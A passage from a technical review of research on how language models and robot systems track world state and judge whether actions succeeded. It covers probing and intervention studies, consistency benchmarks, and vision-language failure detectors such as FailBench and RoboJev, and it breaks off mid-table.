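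The more useful result for step verification is that the record usually fails before the agent attempts an impossible action. Song and Cai looked at failed runs close to the drop and noted when the record's average agreement with the true state over a short window fell below half, and when the agent first attempted an impossible action. Across three environments and two models, the record failed first in 71% to 78% of these runs, by a median of two steps. In most of the others, both happened at the same step, and the action came first in at most 3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in StatefulPuzzle, average agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first impossible action to 68%, 51%, and then 39% at the action itself.

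An impossible action is therefore a late warning, since most of the record is wrong by then. The order of events suggests that the bad record caused the bad action, which is plausible because the model chooses its actions from the record. But the analysis covers only runs in which both happened. It leaves out runs in which the record went wrong but every action was still possible, so an agent would get no warning. The threshold is also generous, since a record that is 84% right may already be wrong about the one fact the next step requires.

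This analysis covers only Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and GPT-4o mini, from 2024. Song and Cai's figures do not support their claim that stronger models reach the drop later. GPT-4o mini reached it at about 19 tracked items, later than the larger GPT-4o at about 16 and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14. Llama 3 70B reached it earliest, at about 10. The exact limits probably depend as much on how well a model handles this record format as on its general ability, and they are weak evidence of the limit for the strongest models of late 2026.

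Stronger models do show a related weakness when the evidence comes as a long stream of images. In *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Thompson (2026) tested frontier models that accept images and text. In artificial scenes viewed along a moving path, their accuracy fell sharply with more objects, more duplicates, longer paths and larger changes of viewpoint, while people remained nearly perfect. He then built a test from three recordings of movement around a campus, each several hours long. Some questions require only finding the right moment, while others require carrying information from one moment to the next. A frontier model with a long context window did well on the first kind but very poorly on the second, and it improved greatly when it built an explicit memory as it went.

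Thompson adds that well-known benchmarks for such systems consist mostly of questions that a model can answer from a single image. He objects, as Kim and Schuster do about the beakers, that a high score on a tracking test is weak evidence of tracking if most of the questions can be answered without it.

### Being right every time

A model that can track a state may not do so every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models, including the strongest available in November 2026. Their 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. In one of the 20 categories, positional tracking, the model must work out where an object is or what state it is in after a sequence of moves. The models could reason in writing but had no tools.

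Each model answered every question six times. The strict score is the probability that four answers drawn from those six are all correct for all four questions in a family, so sixteen answers must be correct. A small error rate lowers this score sharply. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its ordinary accuracy is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one, so the probability for that question alone is 33%.

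| Model | One attempt, all questions | Sixteen in a row, all families | Sixteen in a row, spatial and positional | The same, with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 81.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 31.0% | 7.4% |

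Refusals to answer account for about four points of Claude Opus 5.5's overall shortfall, but most of the failures in the table are wrong answers. The scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human participants got 91% of the original questions right.

Written reasoning helped a lot on the tasks where theory predicts it should. Averaged over the 18 models, more reasoning raised the strict score by 18.7 points on positional tracking and 26.2 points on carrying out symbolic rules, but only 1.9 points on counting objects in images. The positional tracking figure is approximate because that test has only six families of questions. The reasoning can be short. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 tokens per question at its highest setting and 14 at its lowest. Of the 132 errors that models,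 mostly small ones, made in a simple text procedure, 42 came in responses that worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Asking the model again could catch only some of these mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, where asking again could help. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, where asking again would not have caught the error. A different model may not help either, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused almost no trouble.

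## What is represented inside the model

A model can answer a question about a box correctly without having tracked the box's state. It may instead search the text for the relevant sentences after reading the question. These two methods fail in different situations, but test scores don't distinguish them when both give the right answer. Researchers have therefore looked for a representation of the world state in the model's activations.

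### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a fact from activations. To build one for "the candle is in the basket", a researcher runs the model on thousands of short stories, saves the activations *h* at a chosen token and layer, and labels each story with the truth. Training a linear probe means finding a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b* so that

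*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive when the candle is in the basket and negative when it isn't. The researcher then tests the probe on new stories. The model itself doesn't change.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it or even computed it. Activations carry traces of earlier words, and a powerful enough probe could combine those traces into an answer that the model never computed. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the activations of a network with random weights. If both do equally well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model learned to compute the information.

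An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the information. One kind erases what the probe reads, by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*.

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), then *h*′ is (0, 4). The edit sets the first number, the only one the probe uses, to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. Another kind of edit, *activation patching*, overwrites some of the activations from one story with those from another. After either edit, the researcher runs the remaining layers and checks the answer. If the answer changes as the edited fact requires, the model was using that part of its activations. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use the fact, or it may store another copy elsewhere.

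### Beakers and board games

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) applied both tools to BART and T5, which process a whole text in both directions before generating any output. In one set of texts, someone pours, mixes and drains beakers of coloured liquid. The probe was about 75% accurate, not far above the 65% reached by a probe on a network with random weights. Kim and Schuster attribute the 75% largely to easy cases.

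The intervention is more convincing. The researchers wrote pairs of texts that opened with the same description, after which the first beaker was drained in one text and the second beaker in the other. They ran the model on the first text but replaced its activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the other text. Neither text describes both beakers as empty, yet the share of the model's next instructions that would be possible with both empty rose from 20% to 58% for BART and from 38% to 75% for T5.

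Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, objected that a model may not use what a probe finds. They had a BART model choose the most probable next instruction from 100 candidates. Its choice was possible in the current state 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for random choices. So the model either did not track the beakers or did not use what it had tracked. Training it to write out the state as well raised the figure to 70% or 74%, depending on the method. The two studies may be compatible, because the intervention concerned only whether a beaker was empty, whereas choosing a possible instruction can also depend on colours and amounts.

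Stronger evidence came from the board game Othello, in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

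Linear probes for the board were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a random network. Two-layer probes were wrong about only 1.7%, against about 26% for a random network. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because the model would otherwise partly restore the old board from activations they had not changed. After the edit, the model's predicted moves had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the edited board, down from 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, for which the model cannot have memorised moves, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

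Earlier linear probes of Othello-GPT performed poorly because they were trained to classify pieces as "black" or "white". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model does encode the board linearly, but as "mine", "yours" and "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is, and that simple vector arithmetic on this representation could control the model's moves. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that information is missing. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learned the layout of the board.

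Othello-GPT had to predict a legal move after every move, so an up-to-date representation of the board was always useful for its predictions. But a language model reading a story may never be asked about most of the objects in it.

### How small models learn to combine shuffles

The theory of state tracking offers several ways to work out the result of a list of shuffles, but it doesn't say which of them training produces. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small transformers on lists of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every shuffle. The researchers considered four algorithms:

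- **Sequential:** apply one shuffle per layer, which would take about 100 layers.
- **Parallel:** find the answer in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects but, unless TC0 equals NC1, not for five.
- **Associative:** merge the shuffles in pairs, which takes seven rounds for 100 of them.
- **Parity-associative:** first work out whether the arrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, then find the rest by merging.

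An arrangement's *parity*, odd or even, is as easy to track as the light switch, because only the number of odd shuffles matters. Knowing the parity rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects.

To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers changed only the first shuffle in a list and ran the model on the altered list, but at one layer they restored the original activations for the first few positions. If the original answer came back, the effect of the first shuffle had not yet moved beyond those positions. In a sequential algorithm, this effect moves one position per layer. In an associative one, it reaches position 2, then 4, then 8, so the number of positions they have to restore doubles with each layer. Probes provide a second test, because the share of arrangements they can read should grow steadily with depth in a sequential algorithm but double at each layer in an associative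 one.

Both tests gave the doubling pattern, and the researchers found no sign of the sequential or parallel algorithms. Some models learned an associative algorithm and others a parity-associative one. In the parity-associative models, a probe could read the parity from early layers, and some attention heads picked out the odd shuffles. In the associative models, a probe could do so only at the last layer, if at all. Two training runs that differed only in data order could produce different algorithms. Training a model on parity first made it parity-associative, even if it would otherwise have become associative.

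The difference affects how the models fail. Both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then got much worse, but the associative models generally stayed accurate for longer. Two models with equal scores on short lists can therefore break down at different lengths. On lists somewhat beyond its limit, a parity-associative model still gave arrangements with the right parity but put objects in the wrong places. Li, Guo and Andreas note that matching these patterns is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm, and that their experiments do not show whether language models use the same methods on ordinary text.

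### Looking up a fact when a question arrives

Large models seem to rely heavily on looking things up when they read stories. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave three models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

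The mechanism, called a *lookback*, resembles the way a program follows a pointer to a location in memory. As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the marks for the character and the container to the token that names the drink, where they serve as an address. When the question names a character and a container, the model copies the same marks to the end of the text, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's own mark. A second lookback uses that mark to fetch the name of the drink.

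The best evidence for the second lookback is that copying activations from one story into another can make the model give an answer that is wrong for both. In one example, the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. The other story uses different drinks, and its correct answer is tea, which comes first. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" because it had already retrieved the name. Between layers 34 and 52, the activations held only the mark for "first drink", so the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story.

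When a story specifies that one character can see the other, the model uses a further lookback to retrieve information about what the observed character did. The experiments used 80 stories about which the model answered questions correctly, and each container was filled only once, so they show how a model retrieves a fact but not how it replaces one that is no longer true.

### No running record of the boxes

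In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues examined what happens when facts do change. They used a version of the boxes task with sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The text ended with "Box 1 contains the", and Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B each continued it without writing out any reasoning.

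The researchers first tested whether the model represents the contents of all the boxes as it processes the text. They trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the". Global probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object. Local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question was about. Most of the 100 possible objects don't appear in a given text, so the researchers scored the probes only on the objects that do.

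In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%), while the local probes reached nearly 90% (chance is about 50%). The model had therefore gathered information about the contents of one box but not of the others. The local accuracy overstates how well the probes identify a box's contents, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the box in question. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were in it.

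The model might also record a box's contents earlier in the text, for example at the box number in each "put" or "remove" sentence, but probes there did much worse. In CodeLlama-13B, they found only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and 13% of their positive answers were right. Traces of the box's earlier and final contents appeared at about the same depth in the model, so the model did not apply the changes one after another as the activations passed through its layers. If it had, probes should have found the earlier contents in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones.

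Tang and colleagues conclude that the models keep no running record and instead collect the relevant facts in parallel once they read which box the question is about. All these probes were linear, so in principle they could have missed a record stored in another form, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did. But the conclusion also fits how the models handle each operation and the mistakes they make.

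The model handles "put" sentences much like the lookbacks. Early attention heads link the new object to the box number, later heads pass on the object's position in the text, and the last group retrieves the object's name. The early heads are largely different from those used for the opening description, but the model passes on the position in the same form.

### Removal by suppressing an object everywhere

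"Remove" is harder to study because it results in a word not appearing. Tang and colleagues compared how highly CodeLlama-13B ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence removing it from a box. As expected, removing the object from the box in question lowered its rank. But removing it from a different box also lowered its rank by a smaller amount.

They then trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had never been there, or had been removed. Within a "remove" sentence, the probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number, and they were more accurate at the box number. Erasing this signal at the object's name, in an early layer, made the model list the object again. Erasing it at the box number didn't change whether the model listed the object, so the model wasn't using the information there, even though the probes detected it more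 accurately.

The model therefore attaches the removal signal to "the jar" rather than to "the jar in Box 2". Tang and colleagues call this signal a remove tag, and it suppresses the object whichever box the question asks about. This always gives the right result in the ordinary boxes task, because no two boxes contain the same object. Once an object is removed from its box, it isn't in any other, so a test score can't show that the model ignored which box it left.

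### Three failures that the tag predicts

If removal works this way, models should make mistakes in three situations that the original task leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each.

In the first case, the removal has no effect because the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0". A model that tags "the hat" as removed will wrongly leave it out. In the second, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. In the third, the text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag corrected the error.

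| Situation | Left out: CodeLlama-13B | Left out: Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired: CodeLlama-13B | Repaired: Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with no effect | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed and put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

All three failures occurred in the smaller model, and two of them were common in the larger one. In those two situations, the repair worked in well over half of the cases, which is good evidence that the tag causes most of the errors. The repair rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best-performing layer. The repair helped less with objects that came back, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last, and erasing the tag doesn't provide that information. The larger model's 50% repair rate is weak evidence because it is based on only about three cases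 (1% of 300 texts).

Software agents regularly encounter the first two situations. Suppose two folders each contain a file called "settings", and an agent deletes one of the files. A model that suppresses the name everywhere would report that the other folder has no settings file. The same error could occur if the agent tried to delete the file from a folder that never contained it.

### Why the small trained models behave differently

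The small models that learned to combine shuffles worked out a correct arrangement for every point in the list, though they also did not simulate the changes one at a time. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the boxes task explains most of the difference. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names the jar, so a model can find the relevant objects by searching for words and has less need to build up a state. A shuffle such as "swap places 1 and 3" doesn't name the objects it moves, so searching for an object's name finds nothing. This fits Kim and Schuster's finding that GPT-3.5's performance fell almost to chance when operations moved the contents of a box without naming them.

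Training probably matters too. Li, Guo and Andreas mostly started with models already trained on ordinary text, then trained them further to give the arrangement after every shuffle. General language models usually don't get this extra training, and the next word in ordinary text seldom depends on the location of every object mentioned so far. An agent's command log resembles the boxes task in some places and the shuffles in others, so neither result fully applies to it.

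The removal experiments also have limits. The main ones used plain text completion without worked examples, and CodeLlama-13B does the task poorly in that setting. After one change to the box it was asked about, it listed the contents exactly only 5% of the time, or 13% excluding empty boxes. The researchers therefore studied mostly texts on which the first object it named was right. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B reached 91% after one change and 57% after seven. Irrelevant removals lowered an object's rank in most of the other models tested, with and without examples, but the examples changed some details of the mechanism. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and they usually reason in writing.

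### Models trained to plan or act

Other researchers have looked for facts that an agent could use directly, such as whether its next action is possible. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Gemma 2 9B on valid plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. Linear probes on the middle layers could tell possible actions from impossible ones almost perfectly, although the model had seen only possible ones in this training. Probes for individual facts gave mixed results, and could read perfectly whether the robot's arm was empty, but not which block was on which.

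The models' outputs often did not reflect this information. Models trained on random sequences of actions gave every possible next action a higher probability than every impossible one in 79% to 83% of test plans, but models trained on optimal plans did so in only 4% to 19%. This may be partly because optimal plans leave out actions that are possible but pointless, so a low probability need not mean that the model treats an action as impossible.

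The models trained on plain random sequences from problems with three to five blocks never reached the goal when given six to ten, but probes for possible actions remained accurate. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the representations these probes read, so the models may not use them. A developer who read the probe instead of the output would learn only whether an action's preconditions hold according to the text, not whether the action then worked.

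*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) comes closer to judging success. It trains probes on agents in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science tasks). It then shifts the agents' activations away from a direction typical of failing runs and toward one typical of successful runs. The probes predicted better in ScienceWorld, which gives more detailed feedback at each step. The success direction could partly reflect task difficulty, so a probe that predicts success may not be detecting whether a particular subgoal has been met.

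### Models that reason in writing

Written reasoning changes what a model has to keep in its activations. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models that write a chain of thought develop "iteration heads", attention heads that let them use their own text as memory. The model then works somewhat like a recurrent network whose state is stored in the text it has written. The survey also reports a finding from *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) that such models form an implicit finite automaton in their hidden layers, which is a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next.

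Tang and colleagues suggest another reason why written reasoning helps, though they did not test it. In their models, the signal at the box number, which would support correct removal, faded as the list of operations grew, while the misleading tag on the object stayed about as strong. Writing out intermediate states would shorten the text over which the signal at the box number has to last.

Recent work has begun to intervene on models while they reason. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied Qwen and Gemma models as they counted items scattered through a long text. Certain attention heads find the next item, the model updates an internal count, and these steps repeat until the model reads off the total. Disabling those heads raised the rate of missing the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points for random heads in the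 same layers. The effect on the final count was less specific to those heads, since disabling random heads also caused many wrong totals.

Some experimental models reason in a series of activations instead of words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested such models on three-step problems by replacing the activations that held the intermediate state with those from another problem. Replacing them at the start of the reasoning produced the other problem's answer 90% of the time. This fell to 72% two reasoning steps later and almost never happened by the fifth. The model therefore used the intermediate state only early on, so a probe or an edit at a later step could have suggested that it never did.

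These models may also represent only a narrow part of the problem at any moment. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations during written reasoning mostly support the next step, not a plan for the whole solution. That could be enough for tracking state if each line records the full state correctly. In the counting experiment, a reasoning model kept a running total, while the box models kept no such running record of their boxes. But the count only goes up, so the experiment doesn't test whether these models can cancel an earlier fact without also suppressing others.

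## Judging physical success from images and video

A robot usually has to use its cameras to check whether a step has worked. In 2022, researchers at Google built two systems in which a language model directed a robot in an office kitchen, but only the second gave the model feedback on the results of its actions.

### SayCan and Inner Monologue

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) describes the first system, SayCan. The robot had a set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill, a language model gave the probability that the description was a sensible next step for the user's request, and another network used the camera image to estimate how likely the skill was to succeed. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest result. For example, if no sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might get 0.6 from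 the language model but only 0.1 from the other network, while "find a sponge" gets 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

SayCan then added the skill's description to the language model's prompt and selected another skill, repeating this until the model chose "done". It added the description whether or not the skill had worked, so after a failed grasp the prompt still listed "pick up the sponge" among the steps taken. The feasibility estimates used a new image each time and could sometimes steer the robot away from a step that had become impossible. But Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high estimate. In 21 tests that involved a drawer, SayCan chose the right skills every time, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks.

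*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added reports about the world to the language model's text. In the kitchen, a network compared the camera images from before and after each skill and estimated whether the skill had succeeded. To reduce false accepts, a second network predicted from the same images which skill the robot had performed. The system reported success only if the first estimate was high enough and the predicted skill matched the commanded one. In some runs, a person also supplied a list of the objects in view.

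SayCan completed 30.8% of the kitchen tasks in these tests. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding the object lists raised it to 60.4%. The reports helped most when the experimenters deliberately made skills fail. SayCan then completed none of the drawer tasks, while the version with success reports completed 44.4%. Without interference, both completed 83.3%. The 60.4% overstates what the robot could do by itself, because the more accurate of the two automatic object recognisers tested missed 28% of objects.

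A separate tabletop robot, working without human help, completed 20% of its tasks when it recognised objects only once, at the start. Success reports alone raised this to 40%, updated object lists alone to 45%, and both together to 90%, with 20 runs for each figure. Success reports led the robot to retry failed grasps, while updated object lists revealed blocks that other blocks had hidden.

In a simulated version, the model received either a report on whether the latest action had worked or a list of every subgoal that currently held. Results were better with the list on all eight tasks, for example 82% against 70% when the robot had to put blocks in bowls of the same colour. If a tower of blocks falls during a later step, a report on that step alone would not reveal it. The list may not account for all of the difference, because the model that received it could also reason in writing.

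Huang and colleagues note that the model sometimes ignored even correct reports and chose skills for objects that were not there.

### Asking a vision-language model

Many current systems use a *vision-language model*, a language model that also accepts images or video, to check a robot's work. The model receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and judges whether the robot followed the instruction. Based on that judgment, the robot continues, retries or makes a new plan. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) lists difficulties such as hidden objects, poor lighting and ambiguous instructions. Robots often have one camera overhead and another on the wrist, so the model must also combine different views of the same scene.

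Google released the next version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. It plans a task, passes each step to another model that controls the robot's movements, and uses live video to decide when to start the next step. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports two scores for following progress in a video, but neither directly measures how often the model accepts a failed step as complete.

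The first result is 57.4% accuracy on progress classification, in which the model decides whether a task is 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100% complete. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. But the 80–100% range includes both finished tasks and tasks that are 85% done, so even a perfect score would not show that the model can tell when a subgoal is complete.

The second is 91.3% accuracy on finding the moment when a key event happens, such as when a cup is full. The model's answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. In an example from Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, the model is told to give the time at which the task was completed, or an empty answer if it never was. Such a test measures false accepts only if it includes enough videos of unfinished tasks.

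### FailBench

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested the verdicts themselves. They collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, twelve with real robots and two simulated, and used the success or failure labels that came with them. About three quarters of the failures were accidental, and the rest were staged or created by editing the data. They also checked about a quarter of the recordings by hand and replaced any whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous.

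Thirteen detectors judged the attempts: six general vision-language models, two models trained for robot work, and five trained specifically to detect robot failures. The table gives results for seven of them. The mean covers the 13 sources other than REFLECT, which contains only failures and so has no balanced accuracy. The REFLECT column shows the false accept rate instead.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, mean | Balanced accuracy, assembly | False accept rate, REFLECT |
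|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 53% | 51% | 77% |
| Guardian (failure detector) | 63% | 53% | 70% |
| RoboReward-8B (failure detector) | 62% | 50% | 100% |
| RoboFAC-7B (failure detector) | 51% | 50% | 0% |

The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong about roughly one attempt in four. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 90% on one source to 60% on two others. No detector exceeded 60% on one of those two, REASSEMBLE, in which people guided a robot arm to assemble and disassemble parts on a standard board. Combining detectors helped little. A majority vote of the best three reached 78% overall and only 55% on assembly.

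Navasardyan and colleagues think the main difficulty is physical contact. Detectors usually identified when a robot had moved the wrong object, but often missed a gripper that had closed on nothing or a grasp that had slipped. They acknowledge that they based this conclusion on reading a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure. The assembly results fit this explanation, but small parts or a lack of knowledge about that board could also explain them.

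### A bias toward success

The researchers read Gemma 4 31B's written reasoning to see why detectors make mistakes. The model often identified the crucial uncertainty but still answered "success". When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only at it, but no answer. After a failed attempt to stack objects, the model checked for evidence of failure, found none and accepted the attempt. It treated success as the default, so unclear evidence led to false accepts.

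In another recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma's reasoning still described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. Although the model has a recording to check, in such cases it seems to infer the result from the movement, much like an agent that assumes its commands worked.

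The evidence for this bias is suggestive but limited, because the researchers read the reasoning of only one model. The REFLECT results also suggest this bias for most detectors, but REFLECT has only 30 recordings, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 43% of the REFLECT failures in a second run with different settings. Some detectors have the opposite bias. RoboFAC-7B labeled almost every attempt a failure, which explains both its false accept rate of zero and its chance-level balanced accuracy.

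Gemma's wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464, so too little reasoning on the hard cases doesn't explain its mistakes. Longer reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors either, since a model may write more because a recording is unclear. Reasoning can help a model combine facts, but if the model misperceives the gripper as holding something, further reasoning starts from a false premise. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning barely helped models count objects in images.

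Changing the images worked slightly better. The researchers showed a model four frames and the instruction, and had it mark the area that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. They cropped the images from fixed cameras to that area and asked for a verdict as before. When Gemini 3 Flash both marked the area and gave the verdict, mean balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most where the camera showed a wide area and the important object was small, with a gain of about 11 points on one simulated source, but it lowered accuracy on some other sources.

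The improvement seems to come from removing distractions. When Gemini chose the area and Gemma judged, blacking out everything else worked almost as well as cropping, while enlarging the cropped image to the original size removed most of the gain. None of these changes solved the assembly problem, where the best result was about 65%.

### Good results on a familiar robot

A month after FailBench, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presented a detector with a far higher score. Chen trained it on 52,598 recorded attempts, starting from an existing vision-language model, JEV-27B-VL. RoboJev receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. It then converts its scores for the words "true" and "false" into a probability of success, without writing out any reasoning.

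RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new recordings of the SO-101, a robot arm that also appears in the training data. Chen then tested it on 459 recordings from laboratories and robots that were not part of its robot training. The table compares RoboJev with the original model, which received the same images, and with three general models, which received only four frames.

| Model | Familiar robot (SO-101) | Unseen laboratories and robots |
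|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The robot training raised the score by seven points on the familiar robot but had no measurable effect elsewhere. The general models also did much worse on the second set, so the difference between the two columns is at least partly due to harder recordings. The 95.2% is somewhat favourable to RoboJev because some training recordings came from the same physical setting and Chen had examined the test sets while developing the model. On the two tasks entirely absent from its robot training, RoboJev scored 92.5%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3%.

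RoboJev's AUROC on the unseen laboratories was 0.890, which is better than the balanced accuracy of 78.2% might suggest. The balanced accuracy uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, and RoboJev's probabilities there were often too low. The average gap between its probabilities and the actual success rates rose from about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot to 15 on the unseen recordings. A lower threshold might therefore work better in a new laboratory, but choosing one requires labelled recordings from that laboratory.

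Newer general models have improved on some of this material. The SO-101 recordings come from ArmnetBench, one of FailBench's sources. No detector in FailBench's main test scored above 78% on ArmnetBench, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the SO-101 recordings in Chen's test. The unseen recordings come from the Robometer project, another of FailBench's sources. Gemini 3 Flash had scored 83% on that source in FailBench, higher than any model scored on the unseen recordings in Chen's test. These comparisons are rough because the two studies selected different recordings and Navasardyan and colleagues left out attempts labelled as partly successful, but they suggest that a newer model's high score on one source may not carry over to others.

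### Why one source is a poor guide

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) shows how a specialist model can improve on familiar data and get worse elsewhere. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to check each subtask from images taken before and after it. Real failures are scarce, so they created artificial ones from successful attempts. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements, for example by leaving the gripper open. With real recordings, they either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the images, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing appeared to have happened.

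On three real-world test sets, Guardian checked actions with 77% to 86% accuracy, matching or beating GPT-4o on each. FailBench includes samples from two of Guardian's own datasets, one used for training and one collected by the same team for testing. Guardian's balanced accuracy on these was 85% and 74%, compared with 56% and 58% for the general model it was based on. On FailBench's other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 59.6% and its base model 63.9%. All five specialist failure detectors had lower averages than their base models, though the difference was negligible for two.

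One reason is that a single source usually has the same robots, camera positions and kinds of task throughout, so a detector can learn what failure looks like there without learning to recognise it elsewhere. Artificial failures can also contain clues that real ones lack. If many training failures have identical first and last images, a detector can learn to look for a lack of change, which will not help it detect a failed insertion where the peg moves most of the way into the hole.

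Sources also define success differently. In RH20T, operators rated attempts from 0 to 9, and FailBench counts every rating of 2 or more as a success. In BotFails, any abnormal moment makes the whole attempt a failure, even if the robot completes the task. A detector that has learned one standard will appear to make mistakes when judged by the other. A robot's subgoals raise the same problem. For example, a detector can't determine whether "put the cup on the shelf" allows the cup to lie on its side unless the instruction specifies it.

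Published scores can also depend on the mix of successes and failures in a test. RoboFAC reports 80.6% accuracy on 960 failures and 244 successes, where always answering "failure" would score 79.7%. On a FailBench sample of 30 failures and 30 successes, RoboFAC-7B correctly identified all the failures but only two of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 53%.

### When a checker helps a robot

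Pacaud and colleagues also measured how a checker affects a working robot's performance. Their robot arm placed food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half the runs, a person interfered by moving or swapping objects. The checker examined the plan and each subtask, and the robot could retry up to three times.

| Checker | Tasks completed without interference | Tasks completed with interference |
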